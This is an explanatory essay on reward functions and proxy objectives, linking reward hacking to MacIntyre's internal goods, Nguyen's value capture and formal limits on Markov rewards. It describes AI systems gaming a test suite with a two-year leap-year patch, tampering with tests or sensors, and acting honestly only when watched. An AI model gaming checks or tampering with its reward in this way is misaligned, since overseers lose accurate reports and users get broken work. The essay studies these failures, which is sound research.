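# Reward functions as AI objectives, and how proxy measures displace the intended goal

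## What is a reward function, and what is it supposed to stand for?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to the action or its result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board and video games, robots that walk and grasp, and more recently the language models behind chat assistants and coding tools.

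In all these uses, the number stands for something people want. Sometimes it matches that goal exactly, as when the designers of a chess program want it to win and set the reward at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. More often, designers cannot measure what they want directly, so they settle for a proxy reward, a number they hope will rise and fall with what they care about. Problems arise when training increases the proxy but not the thing it stands for.

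### States, actions and returns

Some vocabulary first.

- The state is the situation at a given moment: the position on a chessboard, or the text of a program together with its latest error message.
- An action is a move available in that state, such as advancing a pawn or changing a line of code.
- The policy, written π, is the system's way of choosing actions. For each state it gives the probability of each action, and training works by changing these probabilities.
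- The reward, r, is the number that arrives after an action.
- The return, G, is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Suppose an office robot has a parcel to deliver. The first two moves use battery power, for a reward of −1 each, and the third completes the delivery, for +10. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A second policy picks up a dropped pen at once, for +2, and then stands still, which gives a return of 2, so training will favour the delivery. With γ = 0.5, the return for the delivery falls to −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, while the pen is still worth 2, so training will favour the pen. The rewards are the same, so the reward function and the discount factor together define the objective.

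The environment and the policy usually both involve some chance, so the policy is trained to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many attempts.

### Goal, success and measured output

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, depends on the assumption that a designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward completes the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues question that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguish the intended rewards, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed rewards, which the system receives. An implemented reward function, typically a computer program running on a nearby machine, produces the observed rewards, and that program can differ from what its designers intended.

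The intended side itself divides into the goal and the result that would count as achieving it. Suppose a clinic's registration form rejects every patient born on 29 February because a function that should return the number of days in February for a given year always returns 28. The developers ask an AI to repair the program and train it with a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes their test suite and 0 if it does not. The suite checks 1996 and 2000, when February had 29 days, and 2023, when it had 28.

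The intended goal here is software that works for its users. It succeeds if it behaves correctly on all inputs, which means returning the right number of days for any year. The measured output is whether it passes the test suite, and the training algorithm uses no other signal.

| Repair | Passes the test suite | Right for every year | Works for today's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calendar rule: 29 days every fourth year, except in century years not divisible by 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
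| 29 days every fourth year, no exceptions | Yes | No (wrong for 1900 and 2100) | Yes |
| 29 days in 1996 and 2000, 28 in all other years | Yes | No | No |
| No change | No | No | No |

The goal, success and measured output all agree for the full calendar rule. They disagree for the repair that lists two years, which earns the full reward even though a patient born on 29 February 1988 still cannot register. The rule without exceptions is wrong about 1900, so it doesn't meet the developers' definition of success, but the clinic still gets what it wanted because no living patient was born that year. Conversely, a function that is right for every year but so slow that patients give up on the form would meet the definition of success without achieving the clinic's goal.

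Substitutions of this kind are common. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Designers may check whether a function passes its test cases instead of whether it always behaves as intended, or measure the time people spend on a website instead of their satisfaction. They do this because no one can run a function on every possible input, and a website can't record satisfaction directly.

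Any reference to "the" intended goal involves a choice about what should count as the goal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists several things an AI system might answer to: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can differ even in the clinic example. If the developers' instruction was "make the tests pass", the list of two years satisfies it literally, but misses their intention and does nothing for the interests of the patients, who gave no instructions. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against extreme literalism, but much less clarity about which of the other candidates should replace it.

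### Misspecification

Researchers often write the goal as r* and the proxy as r̃. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward hacking in language models, defines r*(x, y) as the true worth of an output y in response to a situation x, and r̃(x, y) as the reward that training uses. Reward misspecification occurs whenever r̃ does not preserve the ordering that r* gives.

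The definition is based on how r̃ and r* rank behaviours because the harm comes from ranking two behaviours differently. A difference in the size of the numbers can be harmless. If r̃ were always exactly double r*, every comparison between two policies would have the same result, and training would aim at the same behaviour.

The first way the clinic's reward differs from the goal is that it gives 1 to three repairs of unequal worth. Wang and colleagues call such groups equivalence classes, and their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed evaluator. Discounting can turn such a tie into a preference for a useless repair over a sound one. Suppose the AI can write the useless list of two years in three steps, while the full calendar rule takes five. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 at the third step and about 0.66 at the fifth, so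 the list earns more than the rule.

A proxy can also reverse an ordering. A repair could follow the full calendar rule but return "29" as text, which works in the registration form but fails the tests. That repair should rank far above the list of two years, but r̃ ranks it below.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a cleaning robot to show how a small change in what a proxy omits can make the omission bad rather than tolerable. A house has three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen at 0, though the owner values these at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, it is still incomplete, but it never scores the worse of two options higher. In this example, a proxy can reverse the owner's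 ranking exactly when the omitted rooms are together worth more than one of the counted rooms. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if there is a strict reversal, whereas under Wang and colleagues' wording, a proxy is already misspecified if it ties two options to which r* gives different values.

r* is notation for the true reward, which nobody can compute for most tasks worth automating. When researchers report that the true reward fell while the proxy rose, they have usually substituted a better measure than the proxy, such as a larger set of tests or an expert's verdict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. Those metrics are also proxies, but they have the advantage that training has not been optimizing them.

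### Where the number comes from

Designers have four main ways to produce a reward. They can write it by hand as a formula, which for the clinic might give a point for each error message that disappears. They can learn it from human judgement by having people compare pairs of repairs and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict their verdicts. Its predictions then serve as the reward. They can have a program compute the reward by checking the output, as the clinic's test suite does and as a proof checker does in mathematics. This is called a verifiable reward. Or they can have a judge, usually another language model, score the output against written criteria. This is called a rubric reward, and one criterion for the clinic might be that the code treats century years correctly.

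Changing the source of the reward does not by itself close the gap between r̃ and r*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious errors of hard-coded ones but can still produce reward hacking, even in simple environments. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that human feedback, AI judges and program checkers all compress a many-sided objective into a score that holds less information. This is plausible for the clinic, where "works for patients" has become three yes-or-no checks. How much the lost information matters is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the source.

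### Hacking, tampering and ordinary failure

Reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward by behaviour that fails the intended goal. The list of two years is a small example. An AI that leaves the faulty function as it was also fails the clinic, but it correctly scores 0. This is ordinary failure, which can happen even under a perfect reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learned rewards, calls it the reward-result gap and lists rare rewards, stalled training and too little exploration as possible causes. For example, if the AI almost never finds a repair that passes, nearly every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Better training can fix that problem, but it may make matters worse when the reward is hackable.

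An unexpected route to a high reward may be a hack or a discovery, and only a comparison with the intended goal can show which. The same research agenda points out that loopholes need to be separated from creative solutions that people do want, and gives move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of such a solution.

Reward tampering is reward hacking that works by changing the process that produces the reward. In the clinic, the AI might alter the test suite so that it reports a pass whatever the tested function returns. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In their example, a simulated agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent would be tampering with the function if it changed the formula so that rocks increased its reward,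 and with the input if it fed the formula a false picture of the goal area.

The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. If a system exploits a badly chosen reward, its designers need a more accurate one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that a more accurate reward may not help if the system interferes with the machinery that produces the reward, and that designers may instead need to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback.

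The distinction between exploiting a reward and tampering with it is hard to maintain, however. Roger and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discuss a vault that should contain a diamond, with sensors that report whether it does. A system that fools the sensors is exploiting the reward as written if that reward is +1 for the appearance of a diamond, but it is tampering if the reward is +1 for an actual diamond. The clinic example has the same ambiguity, since it depends on whether the developers wrote down "the tests pass" or "the function is right". Skalse and colleagues also call the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering, provided the state records its effects.

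Authors also disagree about the wider term, "reward hacking". For Skalse and colleagues, it means that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward for some state and action. Taken literally, this criterion is odd, because a proxy equal to a hundred times the true reward would meet it wherever the true reward is positive, yet would rank every policy correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and "specification gaming" as synonyms, and sorts cases by whether the fault lies in the reward or in a loosely constrained environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Roger and colleagues' glossary divides reward hacking into specification gaming and tampering. These definitions mostly leave out intention,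 but Roger and colleagues include it in "measurement tampering", where a system purposefully subverts several measurements at once.

The broadest usage of "reward hacking" does not require reinforcement learning. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) applies the term wherever one measure stands in for another. One of his examples is a model trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It learned which hospitals had more pneumonia patients, used that to make its predictions, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Many researchers would call this a spurious correlation and not count it as a reward hack, so two surveys of how common reward hacking is may count different things. Whether the clinic's fourth-year rule is a hack also depends on the standard, since the rule is a good repair if it only has to work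 for the clinic's patients but a hack if it has to work for every possible year.

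## What makes a standard of excellence internal to an activity?

The clinic's developers could state in one sentence what their function should do, but nobody could say so briefly what makes a good diagnosis, a good proof or a good game of chess. Doctors, mathematicians and chess players have worked out what counts as good over generations of practice, and newcomers learn it from them. Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) gave an influential philosophical account of such standards in *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from chapter 14 of his book *After Virtue*.

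### Practices

MacIntyre calls an activity of this kind a practice, and he gives the word a narrower meaning than it usually has. His definition has several parts:

- A practice is coherent and complex. Chess, football, architecture and farming qualify, but tic-tac-toe, throwing a football with skill, bricklaying and planting turnips do not. Every practice needs technical skills, but a set of skills is not yet a practice, even if people enjoy using them.
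- It is socially established and cooperative. Chess opponents compete, but they share the rules and a sense of what good play looks like, and they inherited both from earlier players.
- People obtain its internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence, and those standards partly define the activity. Someone who pushes chess pieces around with no interest in whether a move is strong or weak is hardly playing chess.
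- Over time, the effort to excel extends what people can do and also changes their idea of what the activity is for.

Portrait painting shows how an activity's aims can change. Medieval painters treated a saint's face as an icon and did not ask whether it resembled the actual saint. In the fifteenth century, some Flemish and German painters made likeness central. In MacIntyre's view, Rembrandt combined the two in naturalistic portraits that were also a new kind of icon.

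### The child who plays for sweets

MacIntyre explains internal and external goods with a story about teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win. But as long as sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating will work. If the child could win one honest game in five, honest play would bring an average of 60 cents' worth of sweets a week, while undetected cheating would bring a dollar's worth.

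MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually value what chess itself offers, which he describes as a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who cheats at that point is defeating himself or herself, not the teacher.

The child's reasons for playing change, though the rules, the opponent and the reward can stay the same. A child who wants only sweets values an undetected cheat as much as an honest win, but a child who wants to play well finds the cheat worthless even if nobody ever finds out, because it involves no good chess. This child still cares about winning, but may value a close loss to a strong player more than an easy win, and has reason to look for stronger opponents rather than avoid them.

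MacIntyre doesn't explain how the change comes about, and writes only "so we may hope". The teacher could not simply have offered the child the goods of chess at the start, because people learn to recognise those goods by playing. The teacher also couldn't easily tell whether the change had happened, because a child who still wanted only sweets, but thought the teacher would notice any cheating, might make the same moves.

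The same reasoning applies to students. *Missing the point?*, a short University of Edinburgh blog post on MacIntyre, suggests that a student who relies uncritically on generative AI may still get the credential but loses the disciplined inquiry and development of judgement that the course was meant to provide.

### Who gets the goods, and who can judge them

External goods, such as money, status and prestige, come with a practice by circumstance, and there are always other ways to get them. They belong to whoever wins them, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. People can get internal goods only through the practice or one very like it. They compete to excel, but their achievements benefit everyone who takes part. MacIntyre's examples are J. M. W. Turner, who transformed the painting of seascapes, and the cricketer W. G. Grace, who advanced the art of batting.

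Newcomers have to accept that the best existing standards have authority over their tastes. Someone new to baseball who won't believe that others know better when to throw a fastball will never learn to appreciate good pitching. The standards remain open to criticism, but MacIntyre thinks people without the relevant experience are not competent to judge internal goods.

This is why he thinks practices depend on honesty, justice and courage. Learners must listen to criticism and take risks, and those who judge them must be fair. A professor who grades two students on merit and a third on eye colour is not applying the subject's standards to the third.

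Practices also depend on institutions, and MacIntyre accepts that no practice lasts long without them. Medicine is a practice and a hospital is an institution, as are chess clubs, laboratories and universities. Institutions have to raise money, and they reward people with money, power and status. The people who uphold a practice's standards therefore depend on an organisation that deals in external goods, and the organisation's need to acquire and compete can displace their care for the work. MacIntyre thinks a practice can resist this only through the virtues of its participants.

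### Good mathematics

In *What is good mathematics?*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes the standards of one practice in detail. Peli Grietzer, who writes about AI and philosophy, has since drawn on both this essay and MacIntyre's account.

Tao lists 21 qualities that can make mathematics good, and ends the list with "etc., etc." They include rigour (every detail is correct and complete), elegance (perhaps reaching a difficult result with minimal effort), and strength (for example, a result that goes as far as the known counterexamples allow). The list also includes clear exposition, good taste in choosing problems, and usefulness to later work.

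Tao sees no obvious way to rank all mathematics on a single scale and finds no general agreement about how much each quality should count. The best weighting depends partly on the state of the field. A mature field may benefit most from rigorous, systematic theory, while a new field may benefit most from conjectures and loose experiments. Any fixed set of weights would therefore suit some fields badly and would stop suiting the others as they developed.

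Tao also warns against pursuing one or two qualities at the expense of the rest. In one scenario, mathematicians keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of classical results but discover nothing new. Their field looks busy for a while, then risks losing its relevance and its appeal to younger mathematicians. He calls these scenarios hypothetical and somewhat exaggerated, so they show how a field could decline without showing how often it happens.

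Even a good score on every listed quality would leave something out. Tao's case study is Szemerédi's theorem. Roughly, any set containing a fixed share of all the whole numbers, however small the share, must contain evenly spaced runs of every length, such as the four-number run 5, 11, 17, 23. Endre Szemerédi's proof was intricate and hard to follow, and it did not provide the improved numerical bounds that had partly motivated the problem. A judge who cared mainly about clarity or those bounds would have marked it down.

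But the proof introduced a way to approximate extremely large networks by simple models, which turned out to have a huge number of other uses. Other mathematicians then found three quite different routes to the theorem. Using ideas from several of these, Tao and Ben Green proved that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced runs of every length. One valuable ingredient came from a paper that had failed on rigour. Its authors had retracted it because of an unrelated error, which they later repaired.

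Tao concludes that good mathematics depends both on "local" qualities, such as rigour and elegance, and on the "global" question of how a result fits with other work. This fit is hard to assess without hindsight. A referee who checked the steps of Szemerédi's proof when it appeared could not have known how widely it would be used. Mathematicians sometimes sense that work is "on to something", but Tao calls this sense undefinable.

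He also tentatively conjectures that the listed qualities are aspects of a single, universal notion of good mathematics, because work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in others. One famous success cannot establish this, since a line of research that led nowhere would probably not have been chosen as a case study. If he is right, though, experts may be responding to something real that isn't on the list.

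### Value capture

MacIntyre says that institutions can corrupt practices but gives little detail about how. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes one way. A person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters an explicit version of those values, typically simplified or turned into a number. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Value capture differs from Goodhart's law in that it concerns what happens to the people who aim at a measure, rather than to the measure itself.

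Nguyen's main example is law school rankings, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served local communities. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants relied on them. Many schools abandoned missions that did not count in the ranking formula, since they quickly lost donations and applicants when their rank dropped.

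Nguyen distinguishes the administrators from the students. The administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure, much as the child plays chess for sweets. Many of the students underwent value capture, because they came to want the "best" school and used the ranking to decide which school that was.

Capture can also be hard to detect from what people say. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth and understanding, yet judge each article by its citations. Nguyen contrasts this with controlled use of a proxy. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether it helps, and change or drop the target if it doesn't.

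Nguyen doubts that institutions can supply a better metric. In an example he borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, English land was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so only people with local knowledge could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which lets a distant official administer it, but it doesn't show how many people the land can feed. Large organisations need measures that different people can apply in the same way and then add up, so they have to leave out whatever takes local knowledge to see.

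The problem can arise even when practitioners choose the measure themselves. Nguyen tells a slightly fictionalised story from his own university, in which he and other humanities staff set targets to put to the administration. They settled on 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to push for creative work, but the group had no measure of creativity that successive representatives could track for years.

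### The goal of a game and the purpose of playing

Scores do not always have this effect. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems bring so much pleasure in games when they can drain it from work and education. Part of his answer is a distinction between a game's goal and the purpose of playing. The goal of a board game may be to collect the most points, while the purpose may be to have a good evening with friends. Kirkus Reviews' review of the book describes "striving play" as play in which the goal and purpose differ. The player tries hard to win for the sake of the struggle. In "achievement play", the player wants the win itself.

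In MacIntyre's story, the child who comes to love chess still has checkmate as a goal, but the child's purpose is now to play well. Cheating can achieve the goal while defeating the purpose. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, adds that players can discard a game's score when the game ends, or never play again if they dislike it. An employee who ignores the score at work, however, may be fired.

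Nguyen and MacIntyre differ over how far a person should defer to shared standards. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of mastering ever harder climbs, and it made him miserable. He was happier once he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them delicately. Climbers themselves broadly agree on the difficulty scale he abandoned, so a standard can come from within an activity and still suit some participants badly. MacIntyre could reply that Nguyen had to learn to climb before he could recognise an elegant climb.

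### Objections

A practice can have high standards and still do harm. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) objects that lists like Tao's count mathematics as good if it has any one of many qualities, regardless of its effects on society. A method for breaking the encryption on hospital records could be deep, elegant and original. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that the pursuit of beauty can lead mathematicians to harmful work.

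MacIntyre accepts that a great violinist can be vicious. He claims that a practice cannot flourish unless enough of its members are honest and fair, but this gives outsiders little protection, since the code-breakers could be honest with one another. The rest of his theory offers a better reply. Practices are only its first stage, and the next two, which concern the shape of a whole life and a moral tradition, could each give someone a reason to reject what a practice's members admire. On this view, a practice's standards are only part of what people should want from it. The 2022 paper suggests something similar for mathematics, which would have to show at least one recognised quality and also avoid a list of ethical faults.

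Outsiders may also have no way to check the experts. Sinnicks (2014), in *Practices, Governance, and Politics*, calls practices "cognitively closed" because people without experience don't know enough to judge the work or those who do it. Sinnicks thinks that if turnip planters insisted their work had internal goods, scholars would even have to reconsider whether planting turnips is a practice. But MacIntyre accepts as a judge of painting anyone willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach. Outsiders can also judge some results, as when a patient who can't assess a surgeon's technique knows whether the pain has gone.

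Experts also disagree among themselves. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston complained that an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had placed his work on a one-dimensional scale from speculation to rigour, and so ignored much of how mathematics happens. Fellow experts can oversimplify a practice much as an institution can. Tao thinks differences over what counts as good mathematics are healthy, because they let people with different talents try different approaches. MacIntyre would add that people who share a practice can argue about quality with reasons, and that standards improve through such criticism. Neither view gives a single correct ranking, so anyone who turns the experts' views into one number has to take sides.

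The contrast between internal and external goods is also less sharp than the chess story suggests. MacIntyre insists that external goods really are goods, and that nobody can despise them altogether without some hypocrisy. But they may also help create new practices as well as sustain existing ones. Jake Burton Carpenter, who founded Burton Snowboards in 1977, described his start in making boards as a get-rich-quick scheme. The internal goods of snowboarding could hardly have motivated him to create the sport if people discover such goods only by taking part. Grace, MacIntyre's example from cricket, was fiercely competitive and made a good deal of money from a supposedly amateur game.

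In a later edition of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines a chess player of grandmaster strength who cares only about winning, and argues that this player could have had the same good in any other competitive field. But few people have the time or talent to reach the top of more than one field, so someone obsessed with winning at chess has to become very good at chess. Ambition and excellence can go together for a long time. The distinction between internal and external goods survives this objection, since Grace's batting was good because of how he batted, whatever he earned from it. But a desire for external goods does less damage than MacIntyre implies when good work is the only way to get them. The child in his story can also get them by cheating.

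Metrics can also expose favouritism that expert judgement hides. The professor who marks by eye colour might never be caught if the only check on his grades were his own expertise. 99% Invisible recounts Nguyen's example of policing in New York, which began tracking arrests and closed cases. The figures exposed corruption and bias at first, but officers then learned to improve them by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Nguyen admits that he learned the story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence for it.

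MacIntyre says that justice requires uniform and impersonal standards, but he relies on the virtue of the judges to apply them. A metric can help when judges lack that virtue. Nguyen thinks a shared target can be worth its drawbacks when people need to cooperate on a very large scale, as with vaccination or cutting carbon emissions. He sees much less to gain from a shared target for fitness or music. Sinnicks similarly argues that regulation can protect practices by removing obstacles but should not try to prescribe excellence from outside.

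### What a faithful objective would have to capture

A reward that represented the standards of a practice would have to depend on how someone acts as well as on the result. In chess, a record of the whole game would reveal many cases of cheating that the final score does not. It might still not distinguish a child who loves the game from one who plays honestly only because the teacher is watching.

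The reward would also have to combine many criteria whose importance varies between fields and over time. For work like Szemerédi's, it would need an estimate of where a result might lead, years before anyone could confirm it.

A reward based on an activity's internal standards would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, because people who have learned the practice notice qualities that outsiders miss. But experts have favourites and may ignore harm to people outside their field, so the reward would also need a check that the experts do not control.

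Finally, the reward function would have to be open to revision, and designers would need a way to tell whether a change in the standards was an improvement or a decline. For example, a reward for portraits that was fixed when painters made icons would not have credited Rembrandt for capturing a sitter's likeness.

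## Can a reward function express such a standard at all?

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward, a single number received at each step. If it is true, some reward function expresses the goal of doing mathematics well, even if nobody knows how to write it down. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) instead claims that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This claim concerns the abilities that pursuing a reward can produce rather than the goals a reward can describe, and a system could become very capable by pursuing a reward that describes nothing anyone values.

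*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Computer scientists have worked out a precise answer for one natural meaning.

### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the system observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. Rewards are usually Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Their proof lets the discount factor vary from step to step.

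- Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options, even if the verdict is that they are equally good. It rules out having no view.
- Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It rules out preferences that run in a circle.
- Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option C. It rules out limits that apply to averages.
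- Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It rules out absolute priorities. A mathematician who would accept no risk of publishing a fabricated proof, however small, in return for a second theorem breaks this axiom.
- Temporal γ-indifference requires that putting the same step in front of two histories only scales the difference between them, by that step's discount factor. It rules out preferences in which an earlier event changes which continuation is better.

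Independence is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, with an average of at most two complaints a day. Plan A gives ten trips and one complaint. Plan B gives sixteen trips but three complaints, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm picks A or B, then tosses a coin each morning to decide between that plan and plan C, which gives eight trips and one complaint. Mixing A with C averages nine trips and one complaint. Mixing B with C averages twelve trips and two complaints, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers B.

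The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function, which gives each history a number such that gambles with higher averages are preferred. A designer could then set the reward at each step to the resulting increase in utility. But that reward may depend on the entire history, and it can ignore the past only if the preferences also satisfy temporal γ-indifference.

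The standards of a practice seem to conflict with several of these axioms, starting with completeness. A mathematician may be unable to rank a deep but obscure proof against a clear exposition of a known result. If she thought them equally good, correcting a misprint in one would make her prefer it. If she still couldn't choose after the correction, she didn't consider them equally good, and no pair of numbers can represent her view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer can still force a ranking, but doing so adds a judgement that the practice's standards don't contain.

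An expert panel's preferences can also be intransitive, even when each expert is consistent. Suppose one referee ranks three papers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. To get a usable reward, the designer has to combine the experts' judgments another way, such as by averaging scores, which means deciding how much each expert counts.

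### Doing the same thing twice

Temporal γ-indifference fails in some simple tasks. Suppose an AI is translating a manual in which the name of a machine part occurs twice. Translations A and B are equally good, but readers will be confused if the manual uses both. The designer therefore wants a reward that ranks AA and BB above AB and BA, but the state records only which occurrence the AI has reached.

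Write r₁(A) for the reward for choosing A at the first occurrence, r₂(A) for choosing it at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is greater than 0. For AA to beat AB, the designer needs

r₁(A) + γr₂(A) > r₁(A) + γr₂(B), and therefore r₂(A) > r₂(B).

For BB to beat BA, the designer needs

r₁(B) + γr₂(B) > r₁(B) + γr₂(A), and therefore r₂(B) > r₂(A).

No numbers can make the reward for the second choice favour A after A and B after B, because that reward does not depend on the first choice.

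A reward with memory removes the problem. If the AI receives 1 at the second occurrence for repeating its first choice and 0 otherwise, AA and BB each have a return of γ, while AB and BA have a return of 0. The policy needs the same memory, since the word to repeat depends on the first choice.

The derivation is similar to results in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), but on a smaller scale. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, there are two states, and the agent must take a different action in each. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal in this second example also makes both unacceptable ones optimal. To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with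 four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random, so these proportions don't reliably show how often designers will meet the problem.

Researchers have also formalized rewards with memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that "reward machines", which keep track of earlier events, can express a two-state ordering that Markov rewards cannot. The number of possible histories grows quickly, though. With two options at each step, there are over a million after 20 steps, and Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that a system could learn from a reward that depends on history in an arbitrary way. Often a short summary of the history is enough, as with the translator, who needs to remember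 one word. For a language model whose state includes all the text so far, the reward can depend on the earlier choice without added memory.

A reward can depend on how an agent acts, as long as that leaves a trace in the history. A chess reward can depend on every move of the game, and on whether a player moved a piece while the opponent was away. It cannot depend on what the player would have done in a situation that never arose. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example of two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches, so they produce the same history and earn the same reward. Likewise, if MacIntyre's young chess player is honest only when the teacher is watching, and the teacher never looks away, the player earns the same reward as an honest one. Bowling and colleagues exclude the difference by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories.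 The teacher can partly get round this by leaving the room now and then, which turns a hypothetical situation into an actual one that a reward can cover.

### Many criteria, risk and possibility

Tao's list of 21 mathematical qualities raises the question of how a single number could combine them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study tasks with several rewards and a rule for trading them off. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies as the rule does only if a weighted sum of the rewards gives the same ranking.

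Many sensible rules for combining marks are not weighted sums. Suppose one way of writing proofs gets 10 for rigour and 0 for clarity, another gets 0 and 10, and a balanced way gets 4 and 4. A designer who judges each way by its lower mark will choose the balanced one. But if rigour has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the first two ways score 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. The balanced way always scores 4, so no choice of weights makes it the best.

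The designer could instead score each finished proof by the lower of its two marks. That is still a single number, and it ranks the three as intended. The theorem applies to rules about a policy's expected totals, such as the taxi firm's limit on average complaints. Adding memory within an attempt doesn't help with such limits, because the reward for one attempt cannot depend on how the other attempts turned out.

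Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with one about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose a group and its members each have a utility function, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A designer who bases a reward on expert judgement therefore can't avoid choosing weights by handing the decision to "the experts" as a group.

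Reward functions also have difficulty expressing attitudes to risk. Training normally raises the average return, so it favours an even chance of 11 or nothing over a certain 5. In surgery, where one disaster can outweigh several successes, a designer might want the opposite. Economists model caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return across all possible histories, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the system has already gained. Bowling and colleagues give a simple case in which chance first awards 0 or 1 and the system then chooses 0 or 1. A designer who cares enough about steadiness will want the total always to be 1, so the system must remember the first number and choose the other.

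Instructions about what could happen are harder to express. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The system can obey without ever returning, so a record of where it went doesn't show whether it obeyed. Similarly, a surgeon who keeps open a safe way to stop is operating well even if nothing goes wrong. A designer who knows the environment completely can list the states from which return is possible and have the reward penalise all the others. But the list is laborious to make and may be wrong as soon as the environment changes. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with tasks in general. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

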